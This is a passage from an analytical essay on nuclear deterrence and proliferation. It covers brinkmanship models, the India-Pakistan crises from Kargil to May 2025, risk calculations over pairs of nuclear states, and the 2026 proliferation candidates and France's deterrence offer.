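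A government can also exploit this uncertainty. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a state can't convincingly threaten to destroy itself over a border dispute, but it can take steps that raise the risk of nuclear war for both sides. He compared this to rocking a small boat until the other passenger gives in. This tactic, called brinkmanship, favors the side willing to run the greater risk.

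### How much force to use

In most accounts of brinkmanship, conventional military strength matters little. Powell (2015) includes it in the model in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, where a challenger chooses how much force to use. More force improves the challenger's chance of winning if the war stays under control, but also raises the risk of nuclear war.

An example with invented numbers, not Powell's, shows how this can help a weaker state. A strong state wants land that is worth 10 to it and 300 to the weak state that holds it. Each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, and the weak state gets zero if it gives in without a fight.

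| Force the strong state sends | Its chance of winning if the war stays limited | Chance of nuclear war | Strong state's expected result | Weak state's expected result if it fights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 0.1% | +2 | +209 |
| Medium | 60% | 0.5% | +1 | +114 |
| Large | 90% | 2% | −11 | +9 |

Without nuclear weapons, the strong state would send its large force and win nine times in ten. With them, its best choice is to send the small force, which wins only three times in ten. The weak state's army is no better, but the risk makes its opponent hold back.

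This works only because the weak state values the land so highly. If the land were worth 100 to it, it would expect to lose about 10 by fighting the large force, so it would give in. The strong state could then take the land without a war. More generally, Powell finds that the more likely the defender is to be the more resolved side, the less force the challenger uses. He also finds that large wars become less likely and small ones more likely when the risk rises more steeply as the challenger adds force. A weak but determined state therefore has a reason to make the risk rise steeply, as Pakistan could with its Nasr missiles.

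Powell assumes that using more force always brings a greater risk of nuclear war. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, drops this assumption, because accidents and misunderstandings take time to happen and overwhelming force can end a war quickly. Suppose a war between equal armies lasts a month on average and has a 1 per cent chance of turning nuclear. Under Schram's formula, if one side is strong enough to have a 90 per cent chance of winning, the average length falls to about 11 days and the nuclear risk to below 0.4 per cent. The risk of nuclear war could therefore lead a state to use more force.

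Schram's examples are the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 and India's ending of Kashmir's autonomy in 2019, when it sent in at least 40,000 more soldiers and police. Neither was a war between nuclear states, and governments have other reasons to crush unrest quickly. But an Indian general who wanted a short, heavy attack on Pakistan could make the same argument.

### When an incentive to strike first keeps the peace

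Kroenig and Trager reach Snyder's conclusion in a different way. In their model, two states decide whether to start a conventional war. If either does, each then decides whether to launch a nuclear strike.

Suppose state A could destroy most of state B's nuclear weapons by striking first. In a conventional war, A would be tempted to do so. B knows this and would rather fire its weapons than lose them, which gives A still more reason to fire. Both can see that any conventional war would end in a nuclear one, so neither starts it. If both arsenals become safe from attack, A is no longer tempted to strike first, and both states lose the fear that kept them from starting a conventional war.

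To test this, Kroenig and Trager looked at each pair of nuclear-armed states in each year from 1950 to 1992. They counted a pair as stable if each state could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Stable pairs had a military dispute in 10 per cent of years and unstable pairs in 4 per cent, a gap that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.004). After they adjusted for trade, distance and other factors, the estimated chance of a dispute in a given year was about 0.5 per cent for a stable pair and 0.05 per cent for an unstable one. The link remained when they left out the United States and the Soviet Union, and India and Pakistan.

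The margins of error around the tenfold difference are wide and overlap. There were only 46 disputes, and they include threats and shows of force. The measure of stability is also crude. The United States and Israel would count as an unstable pair because Israel had no weapon that could reach Washington, but friendship explains the peace between them better than fear of a first strike does. Bailo and Goldsmith have since tested the paradox differently, by comparing real nuclear rivals with statistically constructed counterparts that never acquired nuclear weapons.

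Powell disagrees with Kroenig and Trager about how nuclear danger affects small wars, mainly because they imagine nuclear war starting differently. Kroenig and Trager assume that a leader chooses it, so a strong incentive to strike first deters both sides from any fighting. In Powell's model, nuclear war can start through events that nobody controls, and this danger restrains the side with the stronger army. Kroenig and Trager concede that under Powell's assumption a less stable nuclear balance can lead to more conventional conflict, though they think such cases are exceptions.

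### Because nuclear war is unlikely, or because it is possible?

People often use the stability–instability paradox to explain Pakistan's behaviour, but they may mean either of two nearly opposite things. On Snyder's reasoning, Pakistan feels free to attack because nuclear war is so unlikely. The political scientist S. Paul Kapur argued in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005) that the possibility of nuclear war makes Pakistan feel free to attack. Pakistan has the weaker army and wants to change who holds Kashmir. The danger of nuclear war discourages India from using its full strength in reply and brings in foreign governments anxious to stop the fighting.

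Snyder's and Kapur's explanations also lead to opposite predictions about making both arsenals more secure. On Snyder's account, this would make small wars more likely, whereas on Kapur's it should make them less attractive to the weaker state, which relies on the risk of nuclear escalation to limit retaliation. Snyder's explanation, unlike Kapur's, also implies that India should be bolder, since both sides would believe that nuclear war is very unlikely.

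### From Kargil to Balakot

General Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's army chief, and a few confidants decided on the Kargil operation, according to the Stimson Center's *Investigating Crises*. India and Pakistan each had perhaps eight nuclear warheads at the time. Pakistani troops slipped into posts that Indian soldiers had left for the winter, and by May 1999 they were 8 to 12 kilometres inside Indian-held territory, overlooking the road that supplied India's forces further north. *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of how nuclear states use conventional force against each other, suggests that the generals expected that India could not retake the heights, would not widen the war, and would face foreign pressure to stop fighting.

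India limited its response in 1999. It used only infantry at first, because the foreign minister, Jaswant Singh, feared that air strikes would escalate the war. On 25 May Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee allowed air strikes but forbade the pilots to cross the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. In 1965, when neither country had nuclear weapons, India had answered a Pakistani attack in Kashmir by invading Pakistan's Punjab. This contrast is among the best evidence that nuclear weapons restrained India.

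But India also found that it could win without crossing the Line of Control. Its first assaults failed, and General V. P. Malik, the army chief, later said that India had come closest to widening the war in late May. India took the key positions on Tololing ridge in June and Tiger Hill on 4 July. That day Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, met President Clinton in Washington and agreed to withdraw. If the assaults had kept failing, India would have had to accept the loss or attack elsewhere, and holding back would have been harder.

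Gunmen attacked India's parliament on 13 December 2001. India blamed militant groups based in Pakistan, demanded that Pakistan hand over twenty suspects and act against the groups, and mobilised nearly 800,000 troops. Pakistan's army, based closer to the border, was ready first. India planned a commando operation across the Line of Control in January 2002 but called it off, and Pakistan's ruler, Pervez Musharraf, began a crackdown on the militants. War seemed close again in May, when gunmen killed 31 people at and near an Indian army camp. Pakistan tested three types of nuclear-capable missile within four days. India began withdrawing its troops in October without having fought.

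During this crisis General Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear forces, described when Pakistan might use nuclear weapons: if India took a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy or created serious internal unrest. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) interprets this partly as reassurance to Western governments that feared Pakistan would use its weapons early, since the circumstances he listed were extreme. Indian planners could also infer from his statement that a smaller attack might not bring a nuclear response.

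India did not attack Pakistan after the Mumbai massacre of 2008, but it responded with force to the next two large attacks. In 2016, after militants killed 19 soldiers at Uri, Indian troops raided camps just across the Line of Control. Pakistan denied that the raids had happened, so it did not have to respond. In 2019, after a suicide bomber killed 40 paramilitary police at Pulwama, Indian jets bombed a site near Balakot, outside Kashmir in Pakistan proper. This was the first time a nuclear state had used air power on another's territory. Pakistan launched its own air strikes the next day, shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot, whom it soon sent home.

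### Four days in May 2025

Gunmen killed 26 people, most of them Hindu tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir on 22 April 2025. India blamed Pakistan but published little evidence linking it to the killers. The day after the attack, India suspended the treaty that shares the waters of the Indus, and Pakistan replied that diverting the water would be an act of war. The fighting started two weeks later. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, reconstructs it as follows.

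| Date | Main attacks |
|---|---|
| 7 May | Just after midnight India hits nine sites it links to militants, five in Pakistani-held Kashmir and four in Punjab. Pakistan probably shoots down several Indian aircraft. |
| 7–8 May | India reports Pakistani drone and missile attacks on fifteen places. In the morning Indian drones attack air defence sites, including a radar in Lahore. |
| 8–9 May | Both sides apparently launch more drones, and India says it destroys another radar. |
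| 9–10 May | Pakistan fires short-range ballistic missiles and larger drones at Indian bases. India strikes at least eleven military sites, including Nur Khan air base near Islamabad, and damages runways at Sargodha. |

Soldiers also fired across the Line of Control throughout, killing more than 50 people. India had not struck so deep into Pakistani Punjab since the war of 1971, and it had never fired cruise missiles at Pakistan. Yet no piloted aircraft seems to have entered the other side's airspace, neither army tried to take territory, and fewer than 200 people died. India avoided Pakistani military targets on the first night to show restraint. This left Pakistan's air defences intact, and India may have lost aircraft as a result.

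Each government tried to match its attacks to the other's, but they disagreed about what counted as a match. Pakistan publicly denied the early drone attacks, so when India retaliated for them on 8 May, many Pakistanis saw the retaliation as new aggression. Even Pakistanis who believed India's account could object that India had answered raids on small cities by attacking Lahore and Karachi. By 10 May, as Clary observes, neither side could have been sure whose turn it was to respond. Jervis had this kind of confusion in mind, although in May 2025 both governments took it as a reason to stop.

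India and Pakistan sent few nuclear signals. On the morning of 10 May, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. About three hours later, the defence minister said no meeting was scheduled. India's strike on Nur Khan air base may also have been a signal, because the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear planners is in the same military district, just over a kilometre away. There is almost no evidence for the rumour that India hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, and India denies doing so.

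American officials had become alarmed before the heaviest strikes. On 8 May Vice President JD Vance called the war "fundamentally none of our business", but the next day, after new intelligence, he telephoned Prime Minister Narendra Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then spoke to Pakistan's army chief and India's foreign minister. The two armies' directors of military operations agreed a ceasefire by telephone at 3.30 pm Indian time on 10 May.

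Several important points remain in dispute:

- Pakistan claims six Indian jets, and Clary found evidence for up to four. A few days after his study appeared, India's chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, admitted losses but rejected the figure of six.
- Pakistan says that the first night's strikes killed 40 civilians, while India says that they killed more than 100 terrorists. Clary doubts India's figure because Pakistan had had two weeks to empty the buildings.
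- Pakistan says that it did major damage to Indian air bases. Satellite pictures show little sign of it, though they confirm most of India's hits on Pakistani bases.
- Nobody has explained in public what alarmed Washington. It may have been preparations to fire conventional missiles or some change in Pakistan's nuclear forces.
- President Trump says that the United States mediated the ceasefire, and India says that the two armies arranged it themselves. The record of telephone calls suggests that American pressure mattered a good deal, but also that Pakistan was already seeking a halt and India was willing to accept one.

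### Ganguly, Kapur and Narang

Sumit Ganguly, a political scientist who has written several books on the rivalry, defends the optimists' reading. In *Nuclear Stability in South Asia* (2008), he argued that the dispute over Kashmir caused the crises of 1999 and 2001–02. He held that India had the motive and the means for a larger war each time, and that the fear of nuclear escalation best explains why it held back.

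Kapur replied that nuclear weapons had helped cause the crises, by protecting Pakistan from full-scale Indian retaliation, and had done much less to end them. He argued that India stayed behind the Line of Control in 1999 because it was winning there and wanted foreign sympathy, and that it held back in 2002 largely because of American diplomacy. Ganguly and Kapur could both be partly right, since India's fear of nuclear war might encourage Pakistan to start a limited war and also discourage India from widening it.

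Vipin Narang thinks both pay too much attention to whether a state has nuclear weapons and too little to its nuclear posture, meaning how it deploys them and when it threatens to use them. He distinguishes three postures. In a catalytic posture, a state hints that it is preparing its weapons so that a powerful friend will step in, as Pakistan did with the United States before 1998. In an assured retaliation posture, a state promises to retaliate if attacked with nuclear weapons, as India and China do. In an asymmetric escalation posture, a state threatens to use nuclear weapons first against a conventional invasion, as Pakistan has done since 1998.

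Narang argued in *Posturing for Peace?* (2009) that Pakistan's change to asymmetric escalation emboldened it and deterred India from large conventional retaliation. In a later statistical study of regional nuclear powers, he found that only asymmetric escalation reliably deterred conventional attacks. If so, Waltz was wrong to expect that a few hidden warheads alone would deter such attacks.

Posture does not explain everything. *Threading the Needle* notes that Pakistan's posture was the same in 1999 and in 2001–02, yet Indian pressure made it withdraw from Kargil and achieved much less in the second crisis. The paper's explanation is that at Kargil India could win a useful victory without crossing a dangerous line. Such opportunities seem to be rare. The study finds thirteen cases in which a nuclear state threatened another with a limited conventional defeat, and the threat worked in only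 five.

India's strikes of 2016, 2019 and 2025 count against the view that Pakistan's nuclear posture makes it safe from conventional attack. India has looked for targets that Pakistan's nuclear threats do not convincingly cover, and has found more of them each time. This fits Snyder's reasoning better than Kapur's, since India now acts as if a limited war will probably stay limited. But India did not send tanks into Pakistan in any of these years, and Pakistan's short-range nuclear weapons are meant to counter a tank invasion.

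Recent assessments by a Pakistani team and a retired Indian diplomat agree more than one might expect. Yusuf, who was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, and Zeb find no public sign that Pakistan took steps towards using nuclear weapons in any crisis from 2001–02 to 2025. They think that much of what outsiders call nuclear signalling was "noise", intended mainly to bring in the United States. Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, also finds both countries' leaders more restrained than their reputation suggests, and expects that they will need outsiders to help end the next crisis. This is a notable admission from a former Indian official, because the Indian government denies that outsiders ended the last one.

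They differ over what has to change. Yusuf and Zeb want serious talks on the two countries' disputes. Sood stresses terrorist attacks from Pakistan and its "full spectrum deterrence", which extends nuclear threats down to the battlefield, and concludes that deterrence between the two countries is still not stable. Clary expects later crises to be more severe. If he is right, leaders' success in controlling earlier crises is not very reassuring, because each new crisis begins from a higher level of violence.

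### Did nuclear weapons cause the restraint?

Ganguly and Kapur can both explain the lack of a large war, so it cannot settle their argument. Better evidence would come from decisions in which fear of nuclear war favored restraint but other considerations favored attack. The most useful would be minutes of a meeting at which Indian leaders had a promising plan of attack, enough troops and no strong American objection, but rejected the plan for fear of nuclear war. Few such records are public. Memoirs and interviews are weaker evidence, because a leader who backed down has good reason to say afterwards that he was preventing a nuclear war.

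If fear of Pakistan's nuclear weapons explains India's restraint, India should avoid the actions that Kidwai listed and feel freer to take others. Its refusal to invade fits this explanation well. Its pilots' refusal to enter Pakistani airspace in 2025 does not, because Pakistan had never threatened nuclear war over a few jets, and modern air defences are enough to explain it. India's suspension of the Indus treaty also fits badly, because Pakistan had warned in 2002 that cutting off its water would count as economic strangulation, though suspending the treaty does not by itself cut off the water.

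More than twenty soldiers died in 2020 in fights without firearms on the border between India and China, and Sood finds that neither government has made nuclear threats since. This shows that two nuclear rivals can keep a deadly clash small without brinkmanship, which makes it harder to credit brinkmanship for the restraint between India and Pakistan. India and China both have nuclear weapons, so the case does not show what they would do without them.

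India's attacks have become bolder even as Pakistan's arsenal has grown from about eight warheads to about 170. They moved from India's own side of the Line of Control to air bases near Islamabad, which is evidence against the idea that more weapons bring more restraint. Better missiles and drones explain part of this, as they let India strike from a distance and stop quickly. Indian leaders may also have learned from each crisis that they could go a little further, which is dangerous because they could cross Pakistan's limit before they know where it is.

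## How risk changes as the number of nuclear states grows

The nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, and India and Pakistan are only one of them. A tenth nuclear state would add nine more, along with many pairs in which only one side has nuclear weapons. Any claim that more nuclear states would make the world safer or more dangerous depends on assumptions about how dangerous each pair is, which the count does not measure.

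### Counting the pairs

If *k* out of *n* states have nuclear weapons, there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 symmetric pairs and *k*(*n* − *k*) asymmetric ones. In the remaining pairs neither side has the weapons. For a region of ten states the numbers are:

| Nuclear states | Symmetric pairs | Asymmetric pairs | Pairs without nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 3 | 21 | 21 |
| 5 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
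| 7 | 21 | 21 | 3 |
| 9 | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 45 | 0 | 0 |

Among ten states, the number of asymmetric pairs, in which only one side has nuclear weapons, peaks at 25 when five states have them and falls to zero when all ten do. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982) based their case for selective spread on this pattern in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*. They assumed that a conflict may turn nuclear if only one side has nuclear weapons, but is unlikely to if both do, because each fears retaliation. The chance of a nuclear conflict then rises as the first few states arm, and falls to zero once all of them have. They concluded that the dangers of proliferation might be smaller than those of asymmetry. On this view, it can make sense to let a state have the bomb if its main enemy already has it.

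The result depends heavily on the risk in a symmetric pair being close to zero. Suppose it is half the risk in an asymmetric pair. In a group of ten states, the total risk if all ten have nuclear weapons is then equal to that of 22.5 asymmetric pairs, whereas a single nuclear state creates only nine. Ten nuclear states are safer than one only if a symmetric pair is less than a fifth as dangerous as an asymmetric one. In a group of *n* states the limit is 2/*n*, or about 1 per cent for the world's 195 states.

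The number of asymmetric pairs, in which only one state has nuclear weapons, is also very far from the point where it would start to fall. A tenth nuclear state would raise it from 1,674 to 1,850, and it would keep rising until 97 states had the bomb. Most of those pairs are harmless, so a single region is a fairer test. Among Israel, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Egypt, there are four asymmetric pairs while Israel is the only nuclear state. If Iran got the bomb there would be six, and if Saudi Arabia followed there would still be six. Only a fourth nuclear state would bring the number back to four. Waltz's argument that an Iranian bomb would restore a balance was about Israel and Iran, and it leaves out Iran's other neighbours.

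History gives the assumption mixed support. The United States dropped the only two nuclear weapons ever used in war on Japan, which had none. But nuclear states have since fought many wars against non-nuclear states, including in Korea, Vietnam and Ukraine, without using nuclear weapons. The Cuban missile crisis and the Kargil War both took place between nuclear states. *Proliferation, Deterrence, and the Likelihood of Nuclear War* (Berkowitz 1985) argues that optimists and pessimists are each probably right some of the time, depending on how well nuclear states can deter one another. That seems correct, but it leaves open what makes deterrence stable, which Waltz and Sagan were already disputing.

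### Intriligator and Brito's model

In *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (1981), the economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito present a model in which a new nuclear state has two opposite effects on the risk of deliberate nuclear war. It adds one more government that could start a war. It may also make all the others more careful, because an attacker has to worry about one more country that could retaliate, or that could take advantage once the attacker has used up its missiles.

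Some invented numbers show how closely the two effects can balance. Suppose each of nine nuclear states has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of deliberately starting a nuclear war, which adds up to about 0.9 per cent. Then a tenth state joins that is as careful as the rest. If its arrival cuts each state's chance to 0.095 per cent, the total still rises to 0.95 per cent, but if it cuts each state's chance to 0.085 per cent, the total falls to 0.85 per cent. The total falls only if each state's chance drops by more than a tenth, and historians and statisticians cannot measure a difference that small.

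In *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, Brito and Intriligator (1996) pointed out that predicting the overall risk of war requires knowing how much more or less likely each government becomes to attack. Most models in economics and political science cannot supply that amount. The two economists thought accidents and other unintended acts were probably the larger danger. Caution does less to prevent accidents than to prevent deliberate attacks, and every new arsenal adds to the risk of accidents.

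They applied similar reasoning to arms build-ups, arguing that some arms races lead to peace and some disarmament leads to war. Two states with large arsenals can each retaliate after a first strike, but if both have only a few missiles, each may hope to destroy the other's in one strike. *Arms Races and War Initiation*, a critique of this model, traces the results to questionable assumptions about when a government would attack and what a nuclear war would be like. The model is still a useful warning about new nuclear states, because they all start with small arsenals.

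### How small risks add up

A risk that looks negligible in one year may not be negligible over a lifetime. If *m* pairs each have a chance *p* of nuclear war every year, and all the chances are independent, the chance of at least one nuclear war in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*m* × *T*)

If each of ten dangerous pairs of states has a 0.1 per cent chance of nuclear war a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in 50 years is about 39 per cent. With five pairs the chance is 22 per cent, and with twenty it is 63 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, like all the others in this section.

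The formula is easy to misuse because pairs of nuclear states differ greatly in risk. Most pairs, such as Britain and France or Israel and India, carry almost none. Perhaps ten of the present 36 are hostile enough to worry about, including the United States and Russia, and India and China. Over 50 years, a single pair with a 1 per cent annual risk is as dangerous as ten pairs at 0.1 per cent each, while 26 friendly pairs at one in a million each would together add only about 0.1 per cent. The risk added by a tenth nuclear state would therefore depend mostly on which state it was.

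The risks are not independent either. A war over Taiwan would raise the danger between the United States and China, and probably between the United States and North Korea as well. In the extreme case where all ten pairs could only fail together, the chance of any nuclear war in 50 years would drop from 39 per cent to about 5 per cent. But that war would involve all ten pairs, so the expected number of failures would be the same as if the risks were independent.

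The risk also changes over time. Governments might learn, as Waltz hoped, or grow careless. If the 0.1 per cent risk halved every ten years, the 50-year chance for ten pairs would be about 18 per cent. If it doubled every ten years, as India's increasingly bold attacks on Pakistan suggest it might, the chance would be about 96 per cent.

Nobody knows the baseline risk of nuclear war. Steward (2017), in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, concluded that the record cannot show whether such a war should be expected every 100 years or every 10,000. The chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without one would be 44 per cent at the higher rate and 99 per cent at the lower. Those years of peace are therefore only a little more than twice as likely at the lower rate, which gives someone who was already fairly pessimistic no strong reason to change their mind.

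### Fewer wars against worse wars

Optimists can accept all this and still argue that nuclear weapons save lives. Suppose two rivals have a 2 per cent chance each year of a conventional war that would kill 100,000 people, and that giving both nuclear weapons cuts this to 0.5 per cent. That saves 1,500 expected deaths a year. The risk of nuclear war would cancel this gain if its yearly probability equalled 1,500 divided by the number of people the war would kill.

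| Deaths in the nuclear war | Yearly chance that cancels the gain | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.75% | 133 years |
| 20 million | 0.0075% | 13,300 years |
| 1 billion | 0.00015% | 667,000 years |

Waltz expected that any nuclear use by new nuclear states would be small and would frighten both sides into stopping, which is close to the top row. Arming looks like a reasonable bet in that row, but it looks reckless in the middle row unless deterrence is almost perfect. At the annual risk of 0.1 per cent used above, one pair of nuclear states would cause 20,000 expected deaths a year and prevent 1,500.

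In this example, a nuclear war kills 20 million people, 200 times as many as a conventional war. The spread of nuclear weapons therefore reduces expected deaths only if it prevents more than 200 conventional wars for each nuclear war it causes.

Experience is a poor guide to whether that condition holds. At the break-even rate of 0.0075 per cent, more than 99 per cent of armed pairs would go 50 years without a nuclear war. Their governments would see the wars they had avoided and reasonably conclude from their own experience that the bomb was worth having, but they would conclude the same if the true risk were ten times higher.

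### What the pairs leave out

Adding up the risk from each pair of nuclear states ignores how one rivalry affects another. India, for example, wants enough weapons to be sure of retaliating against China, which has more than three times as many and is building up largely with the United States in mind. But Pakistan has to worry about India's weapons too, whatever India built them for. There may be no Indian arsenal large enough to deter China without alarming Pakistan. The number of groups of three also grows faster than the number of pairs. Nine nuclear states form 84 such groups, and ten form 120.

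A third nuclear state can sometimes discourage an attack, because an attacker that fires most of its missiles at one enemy is weaker against the next. Intriligator and Brito had this kind of restraint in mind. But a third state can also be drawn into a conflict between others. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, disputes Waltz's view that allies could not drag the superpowers into war, because Israel and Egypt did drag them into a crisis in 1973. Israel reportedly armed eight aircraft with nuclear weapons as Egyptian and Syrian forces advanced. Later in the war, Moscow threatened to send troops, and Washington put its nuclear forces on alert. A count of pairs would miss this link between the Israeli-Egyptian conflict and the superpowers.

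Cimbala also points out a difficulty for Waltz and other realists, who explain wars mainly by the distribution of power. They generally hold that a world of several great powers is more prone to war than a world of two, so they cannot easily apply a theory of deterrence that worked for two superpowers to many nuclear rivals.

As more states acquire nuclear weapons, it also becomes harder to tell who launched an attack. For most of the Cold War, an American president who lost a city would have had one real suspect. If Pakistan put nuclear missiles on submarines, India might not know whether a missile fired from the Indian Ocean was Pakistani or Chinese. It might retaliate against the wrong country, and a third country could exploit this doubt to start a war between two others. Missile tracking and the chemical traces left by an explosion would help identify the attacker, but a frightened government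 may not think it has time for the chemical analysis.

### Does one bomb lead to another?

The arguments so far depend on how many nuclear states there will be, and past forecasts have usually been too high. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (Hannan, *How we learned to stop worrying and love the Bomb*). There are nine today. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, puts the average pace at one new nuclear state every seven years, and none has appeared since North Korea first tested a weapon in 2006.

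Some states have built nuclear weapons in response to a rival's. The Soviet Union followed the United States, China armed against both superpowers, India followed China, and Pakistan followed India. But these states armed one at a time, years apart, and often a rival's bomb did not lead to another. Egypt did not build one in response to Israel's, and South Korea and Japan have not built one in the twenty years that North Korea has had its own.

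A long chain of countries acquiring nuclear weapons, each in response to the last, is unlikely because the probabilities of the steps multiply. Forecasters who describe each step vividly tend to overlook this. If an Iranian bomb had a 50 per cent chance of leading to a Saudi one, and a Saudi bomb had a 30 per cent chance of leading to a Turkish one, the chance of the whole sequence after Iran armed would be 15 per cent.

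Hannan attributes the slow spread of nuclear weapons largely to American efforts to deter enemies and reassure allies. Miller's explanation is similar but gives more weight to pressure. The United States has usually kept its allies from acquiring nuclear weapons through a mixture of threats and reassurance, while treaties and inspections have made it harder for other states to acquire them. Forecasts of chain reactions may have failed partly because governments believed them and acted to prevent them, so their failure does not prove that chain reactions are a myth.

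This makes the record a weaker guide if American policy changes. In 2024, Miller thought the danger was more manageable than many analysts feared. He expected the United States to keep using its role as protector to stop Japan and South Korea from building nuclear weapons. He saw more risk in the Middle East, where he thought Iran might gamble that Israel and the United States would not go to war to stop it, and Saudi Arabia might then follow. Israel and the United States did go to war with Iran. But his argument about allies depends on the United States wanting to protect them, and by late 2026 several were making other plans for their security.

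### The candidates in late 2026

South Korea has moved furthest towards the technology without deciding to build a weapon. About 70 per cent of its people want nuclear weapons, according to Hannan, but the government plans to build a class of nuclear-powered submarines with conventional arms. In early November 2026 the arms procurement agency approved a plan to start work in 2027 and deploy the first boat in the late 2030s, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (2026).

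The submarines would run on uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, well below the level normally used in weapons. Washington has agreed to this in principle but not to an arrangement for supplying the fuel. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea fast-tracks nuclear submarine project* adds that talks opened in June and also covered South Korean rights to enrich uranium and to reprocess spent fuel, which yields plutonium. A second round planned for July had not taken place by the time of the approval. The enrichment and reprocessing rights matter more than the submarines, since a country that can do both has most of what it needs for a bomb. For now Seoul accepts its treaty obligations, and The Korea Times' *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026) reports that the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency welcomed that commitment in November.

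Japan already reprocesses fuel and owns a large stock of plutonium, so its decision not to build nuclear weapons is a political one. Hannan speculates that Japan and Taiwan might decide they need a deterrent against China, but this is not a report that either has a weapons programme.

Saudi Arabia is the potential nuclear state that most worries people who study the Middle East. On 22 July 2026 it signed a civil nuclear agreement with the United States. Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, a hostile but detailed account, says the text opens a route to enriching uranium on Saudi soil, at first to below 5 per cent and possibly later to 20 per cent. The United Arab Emirates had to renounce enrichment in its 2009 agreement with the United States. The Saudi deal went to Congress in August and takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress blocks it.

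Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would get nuclear weapons if Iran did, and an American intelligence assessment in September 2026 concluded that the country had not ruled them out. *Saudi-US nuclear deal sparks fear of arms race across the Middle East* (Salem, Shalev and Gharagozlou, 2026) reports concern that the US deal and the aftermath of the Iran war could together start a regional arms race. The defenders' best argument is that Saudi Arabia would otherwise buy its reactors from a supplier that asked for fewer safeguards, and Mondaq's *United States Opens A New Chapter In Civil Nuclear Cooperation* notes that the agreement binds both countries to a bilateral safeguards arrangement. Saudi Arabia also has a defence pact with Pakistan, which the Washington Institute's *Will Saudi Arabia's New Defense Agreement with Pakistan Have Proliferation Consequences?*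 considers mostly symbolic but still relevant to the spread of nuclear weapons.

Poland's leaders disagree publicly about hosting nuclear weapons. On 27 August 2026 the deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, said that Poland wanted to join NATO's nuclear sharing programme, under which some European allies train to deliver American bombs, but did not want nuclear warheads on its territory. President Karol Nawrocki's foreign policy adviser replied that Poland should host them, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish president's office criticises government for rejecting hosting of allied nuclear weapons* (2026). The defence minister then said that Poland remained "strongly interested" in the programme but gave no date for a decision, according to Fakti.bg's *Poland does not plan to deploy nuclear warheads on its territory*.

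Nawrocki and the prime minister, Donald Tusk, have at times gone further and spoken of wanting a Polish nuclear capability. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *В Польше заявили о намерении участвовать в ядерных программах США и Франции* names the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a lack of the necessary facilities as the obstacles. Building those facilities would take many years, during which Russia would be watching.

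Hannan adds Turkey, whose president argues that it should have an independent capability, and Australia, where there is now some talk of a deterrent. But none of these countries is known to have started a weapons programme. The most likely change over the next decade is that more states will be able to build a bomb quickly. That would speed up any chain reaction of proliferation.

### What France is offering

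In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron offered European allies an alternative to creating a tenth nuclear state. Under "forward deterrence", France would send nuclear-capable aircraft to allied bases in Europe and share intelligence and early warning with its partners. Ten countries have joined: Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Poland, Greece, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Denmark. The Baltic states, which are the most exposed to Russia, have not joined, and Italy declined. Höller (2026) reports in *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe* that France has already stationed one such jet temporarily at Nörvenich, near Cologne.

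France keeps sole control of the weapons and has given no explicit guarantee. Macron has said only that France's "vital interests" have a European dimension, and asked whether a threat to the survival of its closest partners could leave those interests unaffected. He also plans to build more warheads and to stop publishing their number. Hindustan Times' *France's Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check* quotes officials and analysts who think French missiles threaten Moscow more than the American bombs in Europe do, because the missiles can reach Russian cities.

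Nobody knows whether France would risk Paris to defend Warsaw. By Waltz's reasoning, France can still deter Russia as long as Russia cannot rule out retaliation. This reasoning is less convincing for an ally than for a homeland, because an attack on Poland threatens France's survival only indirectly. If Russia took only a strip of border territory, it might think the chance of French retaliation too small to matter.

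The offer should help a little to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It gives Germany and Poland a way to address their fear of Russia that is quicker and safer than building a bomb and breaks no treaty. But it also ties more disputes to the one between France and Russia, so a war that began in Poland could become nuclear in one more way. Neither effect shows up in the number of nuclear states, which stays at nine.

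France's offer cannot replace the American one. According to the Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026), its success depends on NATO's existing nuclear arrangements continuing. Vipin Narang, who worked on nuclear policy in the Pentagon under President Biden, agrees. The offer also may not outlast Macron's presidency. Marine Le Pen leads the polls for the presidential election in spring 2027. Her party has implicitly endorsed the plan, but her past warmth towards Vladimir Putin would make it hard for Poles or Finns to rely on her. If they no longer trusted either Washington or Paris to protect them, they would have a stronger case for building their own bomb than they had before France made the offer.

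## What statistical studies find about nuclear weapons and war

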